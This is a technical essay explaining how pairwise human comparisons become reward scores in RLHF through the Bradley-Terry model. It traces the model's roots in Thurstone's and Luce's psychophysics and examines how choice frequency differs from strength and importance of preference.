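# What pairwise preference models lose about the strength and context of human judgments

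## How human comparisons become a reward score

A pairwise preference model is a statistical model that uses people's choices between pairs of items to give each item a score. The item with the higher score should usually win a comparison. Elo ratings for chess players work similarly, using the results of games. Developers of AI chatbots use a preference model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of AI responses, the preference model converts their choices into scores, and developers then train a language model to write responses that score highly. The usual choice of preference model is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952.

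Converting human comparisons into a reward score assumes that people's preferences fit on a single numerical scale, that a response's odds of winning a comparison show how much better it is, and that the circumstances of judging matter little. Whether these assumptions are safe depends first on what happens to a judgment after someone makes it.

Developers need reward scores because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. After its initial training on internet text, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, at this stage. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, which went through RLHF and related training, names Bush, gives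 his dates in office and stops. A program can check the dates, but developers ask people which of two sensible answers reads better.

### From a click to a stored record

In another of Lambert's examples, a user asks how to sleep better. One response is a single sentence advising a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark bedroom. The other is a structured page with quick steps for tonight, daily habits, a rule of thumb and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. A rater, meaning a person who judges AI responses for training or evaluation, reads both and clicks on the longer one. The developer then stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, which are all that most training programs receive.

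*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of this process at scale. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. To save time, it had each rater rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Its software then split every ranking into all possible pairs, which gave six pairs for four responses and thirty-six for nine. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts.

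The raters who produced this training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call that quite high, and it may be for open-ended writing. But on more than a quarter of the pairs, a different rater would have recorded the opposite preference. Statisticians call it noise when the same comparison comes out differently on different occasions or with different raters.

### From the record to a score

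A reward model gives each response to a prompt a numerical score, which it learns from human judgments. To build one, developers take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. Write r(A) for the number it gives response A. The Bradley-Terry model then links scores to choices:

P(A over B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

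The logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a two-point lead 88%, and a three-point lead 95%.

Predictions depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 100 to both scores changes no prediction, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own, and Ouyang and colleagues simply shifted their scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, the comparisons alone also can't determine whether a good answer about sleep should score higher than a good answer about tax.

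Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become more probable. For each record, the quantity to reduce is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose the reward model currently gives the long sleep answer 1.2 and the short one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the long answer is 69%. The rater did pick it, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater had picked the short answer, the loss would have been −log 0.31, or 1.17. In either case, the correction raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. The correction is larger when the choice was less expected, and is proportional to 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

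For a single record, widening the gap always lowers the loss. Going from 0.8 to 3, for example, would cut it from 0.37 to 0.05. The gap stays finite mostly because of other records, in which raters chose differently between the same or similar responses. If ten raters judged this pair and seven preferred the long answer, the total loss would be smallest at a gap of 0.85, where the predicted chance is 70%. Developers rarely collect ten judgments of one pair, so the reward model has to estimate the gap by generalising from other prompts and responses.

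Mistakes need separate handling because, under the plain formula, a careless click on an obviously worse response produces an enormous loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought this approach to large neural networks, assumed that 10% of all answers were random, on the grounds that people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, however much better one option is. This assumption keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. The InstructGPT loss does not include a similar adjustment.

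### From the score to the language model

Once it has learned from the records, the reward model stands in for the rater. In the InstructGPT project the language model wrote responses to some 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximised the score minus a penalty:

score − β × log(probability under the current model / probability under the starting model)

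The penalty, weighted by β, keeps the language model close to its starting point, because a model trained too far to raise the score begins to exploit the reward model's errors.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers fit the reward function to predict comparisons but then use it to train an agent, which may lead to worse behaviour than the data would allow. A modest error about how often people would choose a response can become a very large difference in how often the language model writes it. If the long sleep answer scores 0.8 higher than the short one, the predicted chance that a rater chooses it is 69%, and if the gap is 0.4, the chance is 60%. With β at 0.1, a perfect optimiser would multiply the odds of the long answer against the short one by about 3,000 for the larger gap and about 55 for the smaller.

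Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model. It scores each response by the β-weighted log ratio in the penalty above, which measures how much more probable the response has become since training began, and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected texts. Because DPO uses the same stored records, it also lacks any information they leave out.

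The method worked despite this. Raters preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself. Contractors who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. These win rates are good evidence that the training moved the model toward what such raters pick, but they are also counts of pairwise choices, so they don't measure how much better the responses were.

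### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Some earlier systems asked people for numerical scores. In TAMER, which Lambert counts among the first projects to resemble modern RLHF, people scored an agent's actions as it performed them. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. They chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. Contractors also took only three to five seconds per answer, and the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, given in under an hour.

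The claim about consistency came from the researchers' experience with raters. Their experiment on the question used no human raters. Instead, a program supplied either the true score of each clip or the comparison that followed from it. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the true scores varied so widely in scale. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better. These results are evidence about which labels a neural network fits more easily, but they are little help in judging which questions people answer more reliably.

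Lambert also makes the common argument that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is true, but it only supports having people judge answers instead of writing them. It doesn't favor comparisons over ratings, because rating an answer from 1 to 5 is also a judgment.

### Where human comparisons remain in use in 2026

Developers now supplement human comparisons with cheaper signals. In mathematics and programming, they can often have a program check the answer and use the result as the reward. For qualities that no program can check, they increasingly use a second AI model to judge responses, sometimes with a list of criteria written for the prompt. Lambert estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent.

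Developers still use human judgments for style, tone and other qualities that are hard to specify, and the leading laboratories still treat their collections of these judgments as a competitive advantage. NVIDIA uses both human comparisons and AI feedback to train its Nemotron models. Chat products sometimes show users two responses and ask them to choose one, and the public website Arena ranks models by such votes. The exact balance between human and AI judgments in the newest models is not public. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments are consistent but have biases that carry over to the trained model. Developers often collect AI judgments in the same format as human ones, asking the AI judge which of two responses is better and storing the answer as a pair of chosen and rejected responses.

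### What the record leaves out

The record of the sleep question contains a prompt, a winner and a loser. It omits how strongly the rater preferred the winner, how long the rater hesitated, what other responses were available, what order the responses appeared in, what the rater was asked to judge, and who the rater was.

Developers often ask people how strongly they prefer one response to another. Lambert describes scales with five or eight steps, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Developers usually reduce these ratings to which response won before training, though a few have trained on the strength of the preference. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same reduction and attributes it to the wish for data that are easy to optimise. It also lists the idea that pairwise preferences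 can serve as a basis for human values as a presumption of the whole method.

Indifference can disappear even earlier. A scale with an even number of steps has no midpoint, so a rater who finds the two sleep answers equally good must still pick one, and the resulting record looks the same as a firm preference. Arena lets its users declare a tie. Christiano and colleagues accepted two answers that a record with one winner and one loser can't represent. They stored "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, and they deleted the pairs that raters felt unable to compare.

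The rater's computer can easily record hesitation by timing each click. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response time as a motivating example of a preference-strength signal that standard RLHF ignores. Because a quick click may reflect carelessness rather than conviction, the method compares such signals only within similar groups, such as the answers of one rater.

The data also omit the context of each judgment. When a rater ranks nine responses, each of the thirty-six resulting pairs is recorded without the other seven responses the rater saw. The triple does not show which response appeared first, although Lambert notes that the way a screen displays choices influences what people prefer. A click can also have opposite meanings depending on what raters were asked. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters chose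 the more helpful of two responses in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. A developer who knows which task a record came from can flip the label, but subtler changes in instructions are harder to correct for. For example, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

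A judgment also depends on who makes it. The InstructGPT raters had not written most of the prompts they judged, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not with human values in general. Someone who has slept badly for years might well choose a long answer about sleep, while someone reading on a phone at two in the morning might well choose a short one. Researchers call such unrecorded influences on a judgment hidden context. A standard reward model receives only the text, so it must give each answer one score for both people, and it treats their disagreement the same way as one person's indecision.

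## The latent scale behind the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model places responses on a latent scale, an unobserved line, and learns the distance between two responses from how consistently people choose one over the other. The more their choices vary, the closer together the responses are. Psychologists developed this kind of measurement for lifted weights and handwriting samples, and the Bradley-Terry model makes the same assumptions.

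### From weights to sensations

In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber studied how much heavier a weight must be before people notice. He found that this smallest noticeable increase, the just noticeable difference, was a roughly constant fraction of the starting weight. *October 22, 1850*, a primer on psychophysics, gives the fraction as about 4% for small lifted weights, so people can just tell 104 grams from 100, and 1,040 from 1,000. "Just noticeable" is vague, since near the limit the same person judges correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone made Weber's law exact by stating that the ratio between two weights is constant when people tell them apart in a fixed share of attempts, usually 75%. This version of the law describes how often people misjudge the weights, not how heavy the weights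 feel.

Gustav Fechner wanted to measure the feeling itself. Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), proposed that a small increase in the stimulus adds sensation in proportion to its relative size. If R is the strength of the stimulus and S is the sensation, then

dS = K × dR / R

K depends on the units. Adding up these small increments from the threshold R₀, the point at which people begin to feel anything, gives a logarithm:

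S = K × log(R / R₀)

If the noticeable fraction is 4%, it takes about 18 just noticeable steps to get from 100 to 200 grams, and 18 more to get from 200 to 400. On Fechner's scale the two increases feel equally large. Dzhafarov and Colonius point out that Fechner regarded this counting of steps as an approximation and that his derivations don't use it, though textbooks often present it as his whole method.

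The counting version was still used for a long time. By the 1920s, educational psychologists were building scales for the quality of handwriting and children's drawings on the principle that differences people notice equally often are equal. Handwriting quality has no physical unit like the gram, so the whole scale had to come from how often judges confused the quality of one sample with that of another.

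### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone taught psychophysics at the University of Chicago and found experiments with lifted weights dull. As he recalled in *The Measurement of Value*, he started asking his students which of two offenses was more serious, or which of two nationalities they would rather associate with. This gave him tables showing what share of students chose each item over each of the others. He wanted a theory that would let him erase some of the entries and reconstruct them from the rest.

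The theory he published in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that people contradict themselves. Each time someone looks at a specimen of handwriting, it gives an impression of a certain excellence, and the impression varies from one look to the next. Thurstone assigned each specimen a scale value S, which is its most common impression, and a standard deviation σ, which measures how much the impressions vary. Someone comparing two specimens picks the one that makes the better impression at that moment. If the impressions follow normal curves, so does the difference between them. The difference averages S₁ − S₂, and its standard deviation is the square root in Thurstone's law:

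S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The term x₁₂ is the observed share of judgments favoring specimen 1, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 0.61 and 90% becomes 1.28. The correlation r accounts for moods and contrasts. A generous mood improves the impressions of both specimens, which makes r positive and has little effect on the choice. An unusually fine specimen can also make the other look worse, which makes r negative and exaggerates the difference.

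Nobody can solve the full equation, because every new pair brings its own r. With a single r for all pairs, a scale needs at least five specimens, which provide ten proportions for nine unknowns. Thurstone set out five cases, and Case V is the simplest. It assumes that r is zero and that every σ is the same. With σ as the unit of measurement, the law shrinks to

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂

In Thurstone's Case V, a specimen that wins 73% of its comparisons with another lies 0.87 units above it. Thurstone thought this case suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal σ to be the most useful.

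Thurstone treated the normal curve as provisional. He defined the scale as whatever spacing of the stimuli makes the impressions normally distributed, and noted that experiments could show this definition to be inconsistent, since a spacing that works for one stimulus might fail for its neighbors. In *Psychophysical Analysis* he reported that most of his experiments gave distributions reasonably close to normal, but that the normal curve did not apply to certain stimuli.

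### Two routes to the Bradley-Terry formula

In Case V, the chance of choosing A over B is F(S_A − S_B), where F is the cumulative normal curve. Replacing F with the logistic function gives the Bradley-Terry model. Cattelan (2012) recounts in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that Ernst Zermelo had independently proposed the same model in 1929.

The change of curve corresponds to a change in the noise. Suppose each impression equals a fixed score plus independent noise from a Gumbel, or double exponential, distribution. This distribution is bell-shaped with a longer upper tail, and the chance that the noise falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The difference between two such noise terms follows the logistic curve exactly, as Yellott (1977) shows in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*.

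The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without assuming any noise or inner impressions. He started from a choice axiom, which Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) state in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*. The chance of choosing A from a large set equals the chance of choosing A from a smaller set within it, times the chance that a choice from the large set lands in the smaller one. Suppose people choosing among three answers to the sleep question pick the long one 60% of the time, the short one 30% and a joke 10%. They pick one of the two serious answers 90% of the time, so if the joke is removed, the axiom requires them to pick the long answer 60/90, or 67%, of the time. The odds of long against short stay at two to one with or without the joke. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and real choices can violate it.

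If the axiom holds and every option has some chance of being the choice, each option has a positive number v such that

P(A over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

In the example, v could be 6 for the long answer, 3 for the short one and 1 for the joke. Multiplying all three by the same positive number would not change the model's probabilities. If r is the logarithm of v, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by v(A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which is the formula for a reward model.

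Yellott connected the two routes with an example about drinks. Someone chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, then among ten identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models that add independent noise of the same kind to every option, only those with double exponential noise keep it the same for any number of copies. This is a decent argument for the logistic curve, but it depends on choices from sets of three or more options. Pairwise choices can't identify the noise distribution, because the difference between two options' noise is also logistic under several other distributions.

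### What the scores fix and what they leave free

Neither route gives the scale a natural zero. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, compare such scores to temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where both the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. In a Bradley-Terry model, the noise sets the unit. The standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of 1.81, so a one-point score gap is a little over half a standard deviation of the noise in a comparison. Once the unit is fixed, the scores can be changed only by adding the same constant to all of them.

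In a reward model, that freedom applies to each prompt separately. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then r(x, y) + c(x) predicts the same choices for any function c. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove more generally that if no chain of choices connects two groups of options, their scales are independent. Both groups can belong to the same prompt. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, their choices provide no information about whether A is better than C. A neural network will still score all four responses, but how it scores one pair relative to the other depends on how it generalizes from other data.

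A missing constant doesn't affect the choice among responses to one prompt, because it shifts all their scores equally. It matters when a developer wants to compare scores across prompts or reject every response below some minimum. Cattelan notes that two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. A response can therefore get a high Bradley-Terry score by being the best of several bad ones. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of current reward models that makes it hard to set a reliable threshold for acceptable responses. It addresses the problem by adding labels that rate responses as good, normal or bad.

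### How the assumed curve sets the size of large gaps

The logistic and normal curves give nearly the same predictions for ordinary choice frequencies. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Both models add the two gaps on the latent scale to get the gap between A and C. The logistic curve then predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 89%.

The curves diverge when one response nearly always wins. For each choice frequency, the table gives the gap that each curve implies, as a multiple of that curve's gap at 73%. The third curve, the Laplace, has a sharp peak and gives the same pairwise predictions as a model of choice that the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969.

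| Choice frequency | Logistic | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 | 10.1 |

At 99.9%, the same choices imply a gap 5.0, 6.9 or 10.1 times the first one, depending on the assumed curve. The raters are the same in every column, so the size of a large gap comes mostly from that curve.

In principle, enough data could settle the matter. According to Yellott, Dawkins's model, Luce's and Case V all fit the many pairwise choices that Dawkins reported about equally well. The differences show up in rare upsets. Suppose six responses are ranked so that each beats the one below it 73% of the time. The bottom response then beats the top one in 0.7% of comparisons on the logistic curve and 0.1% on the normal curve. Telling these rates apart would take about a thousand judgments of a single pair that uneven,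 and developers rarely collect as many as ten for any pair.

Careless clicks further complicate the far end of the scale. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers, which in effect changed the curve that relates score gaps to choice frequencies. A 90% choice frequency means a gap of 2.2 points under the plain logistic, but 2.8 with the allowance.

### Testing additivity on three responses

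The models make a testable prediction. If responses lie on one line and the noise is the same for all of them, the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, so two choice frequencies determine the third. For the logistic curve, the odds multiply. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in each case, so A should beat C with odds of 7.3 to 1, or 88% of the time. If A beat C only 75% of the time in a large enough sample, that would rule out both the logistic and the normal version.

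Cattelan reprints data that allow such a check. Researchers offered 303 economics students in Vienna pairs of universities, drawn from a set of six, and asked which they would prefer for a term abroad. With each "no preference" counted as half a vote, the students preferred London to Paris 66% of the time and Paris to Milan 65% of the time. Both curves predict 78% for London over Milan, and the actual figure was 77%. The fit is worse for Paris, Milan and St. Gallen. The curves predict 64% for Paris over St. Gallen, based on how each compared with Milan, but the actual figure was 58%. With samples of this size, the difference could be due to chance.

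The additivity test needs a closed loop of comparisons. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that without one, a Luce model can fit any choice frequencies. In their example, people compare each option only with a single reference option. Preference data for chatbots often have the same weakness. A prompt with only two responses contains no loop. When a rater ranks four responses, the six resulting pairs do form loops, but they can't contradict each other because they come from one ranking. A single ranking also gives no choice frequencies. To test additivity on a prompt, a developer would need many independent judgments of each pair in a loop of at least three. Even then, a failed test could mean that the curve is wrong, that the noise is unequal, or that the responses don't lie on one line.

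### What unequal noise does to the scale

Thurstone trusted the assumption of equal noise least. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) describes three imaginary handwriting specimens, A, B and C, each harder to judge than the last. The standard deviation of people's impressions is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. Thurstone placed B one of A's standard deviations above A, and C one of B's standard deviations above B, so the gap from B to C is 1.5 times the gap from A to B. But people would choose B over A 71% of the time and C over B 71% of the time, because the extra noise exactly offsets the extra distance. Case V and Bradley-Terry would both make the two gaps equal because they assume the noise is the same for every pair.

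A test of additivity would barely expose the error. In Thurstone's example, C would beat A 84.5% of the time, while Case V predicts 86.6% and the logistic model about 85.8%. Detecting even the 2.1-point difference between Case V and the true rate would take over a thousand judgments per pair. A scale can therefore pass a reasonable test even though one of its gaps should be 1.5 times as large as another.

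His other example is easier to detect. B and C are equally good on average, but C is much more ambiguous. People choose B over A perhaps 90% of the time and C over A perhaps 75% of the time. The logistic model therefore predicts that B beats C 75% of the time, but when people compare them directly, each wins half the time. Noise pulls choice frequencies toward 50%, so an ambiguous response tends to score too low if it is good on average and too high if it is bad on average. Thurstone suggested beautiful handwriting in an unfamiliar script as an ambiguous specimen. Among chatbot responses, it might be an unusually blunt answer or a joke.

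When the choices come from a group, disagreement between people adds to the noise. Thurstone derived his law for one person judging the same pair many times. He thought he could safely extend it to a group in which each person judges once, provided the group "is not split in some curious way". He later doubted that this held for food preferences, giving artichokes and oysters as examples. Suppose half of a group love oysters and the other half can't stand them. Oysters will beat ordinary corn bread about half the time, and a better corn bread about as often, even if 90% of the group prefer the better bread to the ordinary one. Additivity would require the better bread to beat oysters 90% of the time.

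Noise can also differ between prompts, which changes the unit of the scale. Suppose specialists judging answers about tax are half as noisy as ordinary raters judging answers about sleep. If an improvement to a sleep answer wins 73% of comparisons, an equally large improvement to a tax answer would win 88%. The reward model would learn a gap of one point for sleep and two points for tax.

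## Choice frequency, strength of preference and importance

If judgments are noisier on some prompts than on others, a bigger score gap doesn't always mean a bigger improvement. Suppose one chatbot answer contains an obvious spelling mistake and another gives a subtly wrong dose of a medicine. Raters compare each answer with a corrected version, and they choose the corrected spelling 95% of the time and the corrected dose 75% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these choices has a gap of 2.94 points for the spelling and 1.10 points for the dose, so correcting the spelling raises the score 2.7 times as much as correcting the dose.

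The two percentages are choice frequencies, the share of judgments in which one response wins. Strength of preference is how much better a rater finds the winner. Importance is how much an improvement should count when a developer must trade it against an improvement on another prompt. A rater can be certain about a spelling fix but barely care about it, or care a great deal which of two limericks is funnier although little depends on the answer. A rater who knows no pharmacology may find both doses equally plausible, even though the wrong one would put a patient in hospital.

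The 75% could come from raters who all slightly prefer the corrected dose. It could also come from a group in which half know the right dose and always choose it, and the other half guess. In that case the informed raters may find the difference enormous, but the reward model would learn the same gap of 1.10.

### How training can favor the wrong improvement

Score gaps are measured in units of the noise in a comparison, which is the starting point of the argument against using them to trade off improvements. The spelling fix raises the score by about 1.6 standard deviations of that noise, and the medical correction raises it by about 0.6.

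The noise must also differ between prompts or raters, as it might between specialists judging tax answers and ordinary raters judging sleep answers. If judgments of the two doses are more than 2.7 times as noisy as judgments of the two spellings, correcting the dose is a larger improvement on the raters' own scale than correcting the spelling, even though its score gap is smaller.

Finally, training must add up gaps from different prompts, and it does, because developers maximize the reward model's average score over all prompts, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A language model that could change each answer separately would not have to sacrifice one for another, but the penalty has the same weight β on every prompt, so larger gaps would still cause larger changes. If β = 1 and the starting model writes the faulty and corrected versions equally often, the model that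 maximizes this objective writes the correct spelling 95% of the time and the correct dose 75% of the time.

In practice, improving one answer can make another worse, because the same parameters produce both. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 validation examples during DPO training and found that the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it started. When improvements conflict, maximizing the total score means choosing three spelling fixes, worth 8.83 points, over eight medical corrections, worth 8.79.

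So training can favor the less important improvement. The harm depends on whether noise is related to importance. If they're unrelated, training will overvalue some important improvements and undervalue others. If serious mistakes tend to be hard to spot, as wrong doses are, training will consistently favor the obvious improvements. The second case seems more likely in medicine, law and programming, where raters often can't check the part of an answer that matters most.

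### Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best language model from ordinal labels, which record which of two responses to a prompt is better but not by how much. In their setup, a developer has a preference over whole language models that satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility theory. This is equivalent to giving every response to every prompt a value, r(x, y), and ranking each language model π by

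Σ π(y|x) × r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all prompts x and responses y, and π(y|x) is the chance that the language model gives response y to prompt x. The theorem holds for ordinal datasets of any size. For any training algorithm, there is some preference and some set of achievable language models for which the algorithm fails to select the most preferred one.

The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose training could produce either of two language models that are identical except that Model 1 spells correctly but gets the dose wrong, and Model 2 gets the dose right but misspells a word. Two developers both prefer correct spelling to incorrect spelling and the right dose to the wrong one. One runs a health service and prefers Model 2, while the other sells a proofreading tool and prefers Model 1. Their labels are identical on every pair of responses, so an algorithm that uses only these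 labels must pick the same model for both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

The proof is correct, but it assumes labels without noise. If choices are random in the way Bradley and Terry assumed, they carry cardinal information. Suppose the health developer values the dose correction at 3 and the spelling fix at 1, and the proofreading developer has the opposite values. With equal noise on both prompts, the health developer would choose the correct dose 95% of the time and the correct spelling 73% of the time. The proofreading developer's percentages would be reversed. With enough repeated choices, their datasets would differ enough for an algorithm to infer which model each developer wants.

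Whitfill and Slocum allow that strength of preference could in theory be inferred from choice frequencies, but they doubt the assumption about noise that this requires. They point out that people would choose a text without an obvious spelling error nearly 100% of the time, and would choose accurate health information over dangerous misinformation about as often. The Bradley-Terry model would therefore treat the two improvements as equal. They also report that the model fits poorly with what their own raters said they would pay for better answers.

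They also show that two sets of values rank all language models in the same way only if one can be converted into the other by adding a constant for each prompt and multiplying everything by a single positive number. Adding the constants doesn't change the ranking, but giving each prompt its own multiplier can. Assuming equal noise allows a Bradley-Terry model to use one multiplier for all prompts.

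The theorem is a weaker case for cardinal data than it first appears, because an ordinal question would also settle the two-prompt example. Raters could be asked, "Would you rather have the spelling fix or the dose correction?" The standard dataset can't settle the example because raters never compare improvements on different prompts.

### Why one label can't reveal a frequency

Even if noise were the same everywhere, developers would still need to know the choice frequencies. A response in a reward-modeling dataset typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with the public rankings on Arena, where 130 language models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model.

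After a single comparison, the observed choice frequency is always 0% or 100%. Even after three comparisons, a response that raters prefer 80% of the time has a 51% chance of having won them all. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Bradley-Terry formula needs an infinite gap between the two responses' scores to match an observed frequency of 100%. The optimal language model would then never write the losing response, however heavily the developer weighted the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

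They consider this mainly a danger for DPO. A separate reward model usually stops well short of infinite gaps because developers limit how closely it fits the labels, and this keeps the language model closer to its starting point. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on when training stops and how strongly the developer restrains it, which have nothing to do with the raters.

A reward model also learns finite gaps by treating similar pairs alike. If the dataset contains a thousand different spelling fixes with one label each, and 950 labels favor the fix, the network can learn a gap close to 2.94 for spelling fixes in general. This works because a network can easily recognize spelling mistakes. Correct doses are harder to recognize because they differ from drug to drug. If the network can't distinguish the right dose from the wrong one, the gap that minimizes its loss is zero, even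 if every rater chose the right dose. The network's inability to distinguish the doses thus shrinks the gap in the same way as disagreement between raters.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choice frequencies are closest to the true ones, on average over the pairs in the data. Closest means having the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Pairs that appear more often count for more, so the scores also depend on which responses the developer chose to compare.

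Pukdee and colleagues also show that the formula can fit perfectly when nobody has judged anything. Some developers build their dataset by taking every winner from a good source and every loser from a bad one, for example a strong and a weak language model. If they draw the two responses independently, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, and a response's score is

r(x, y) = log(chance that the good source writes y / chance that the bad source writes y)

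A response that the strong model is 19 times as likely to write as the weak one scores 2.94, and a response that both are equally likely to write scores 0. This gap is the same as for the spelling fix, but it measures how typical a response is of the strong model, so a formatting habit could produce it.

### When only the order of scores matters

None of this is a problem for uses that depend only on which answer scores highest. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a developer has a language model write several answers to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score. Doubling the scores, taking their exponentials or squeezing them into a narrow range would not change which answer is shown. A reward model that scores the correct dose 0.01 points above the wrong one is as useful here as one that scores it 1.10 points above.

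Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order. They tested this by training simple classifiers to predict whether a response would win its comparison, without showing them the other response. In more than 12,000 runs, they used reward models to choose the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, although the latter were ahead when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. This is good evidence that best-of-n sampling doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula. However, other reward models supplied the labels in place of human raters, and the researchers did not train any language models by reinforcement learning, which would have taken far too much compute to repeat 12,000 times.

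Reinforcement learning does depend on the size of the gaps between scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two very good answers, one that beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference between them. But with the penalty weight at 1, training on Bradley-Terry scores multiplies the odds of the better answer against the other by 10. Wang and colleagues replace each score with the logarithm of the predicted chance that the response beats the reference, which keeps the answers in the same order but reduces the factor to 1.01.

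The size of the gaps also matters when developers add up scores for different qualities. In another example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference 90% of the time for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness. A second response beats it only 45% of the time for helpfulness but 99% for harmlessness. Their Bradley-Terry scores add up to the same total, because the second response's higher harmlessness score makes up for its lower helpfulness score. With the transformed scores, training favors the first, more balanced response by a factor of 1.8. In experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the transformed scores produced better language models than the raw scores at every penalty strength.

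*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when the starting model's responses all get similar scores, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. A developer can partly make up for small gaps between scores by lowering β, because dividing β by ten has the same effect on the optimal language model as multiplying all scores by ten. But one value of β can't correct gaps that are too small on medical prompts and too large on spelling prompts.

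Some researchers would rather optimize choice frequency itself. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that a form of win rate is the only way to evaluate a language model that respects both the preferences in the data and how common different cases are. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also propose maximizing choice frequency, because the Bradley-Terry scale gives too much weight to tiny gains near 100%. On that scale, going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%.

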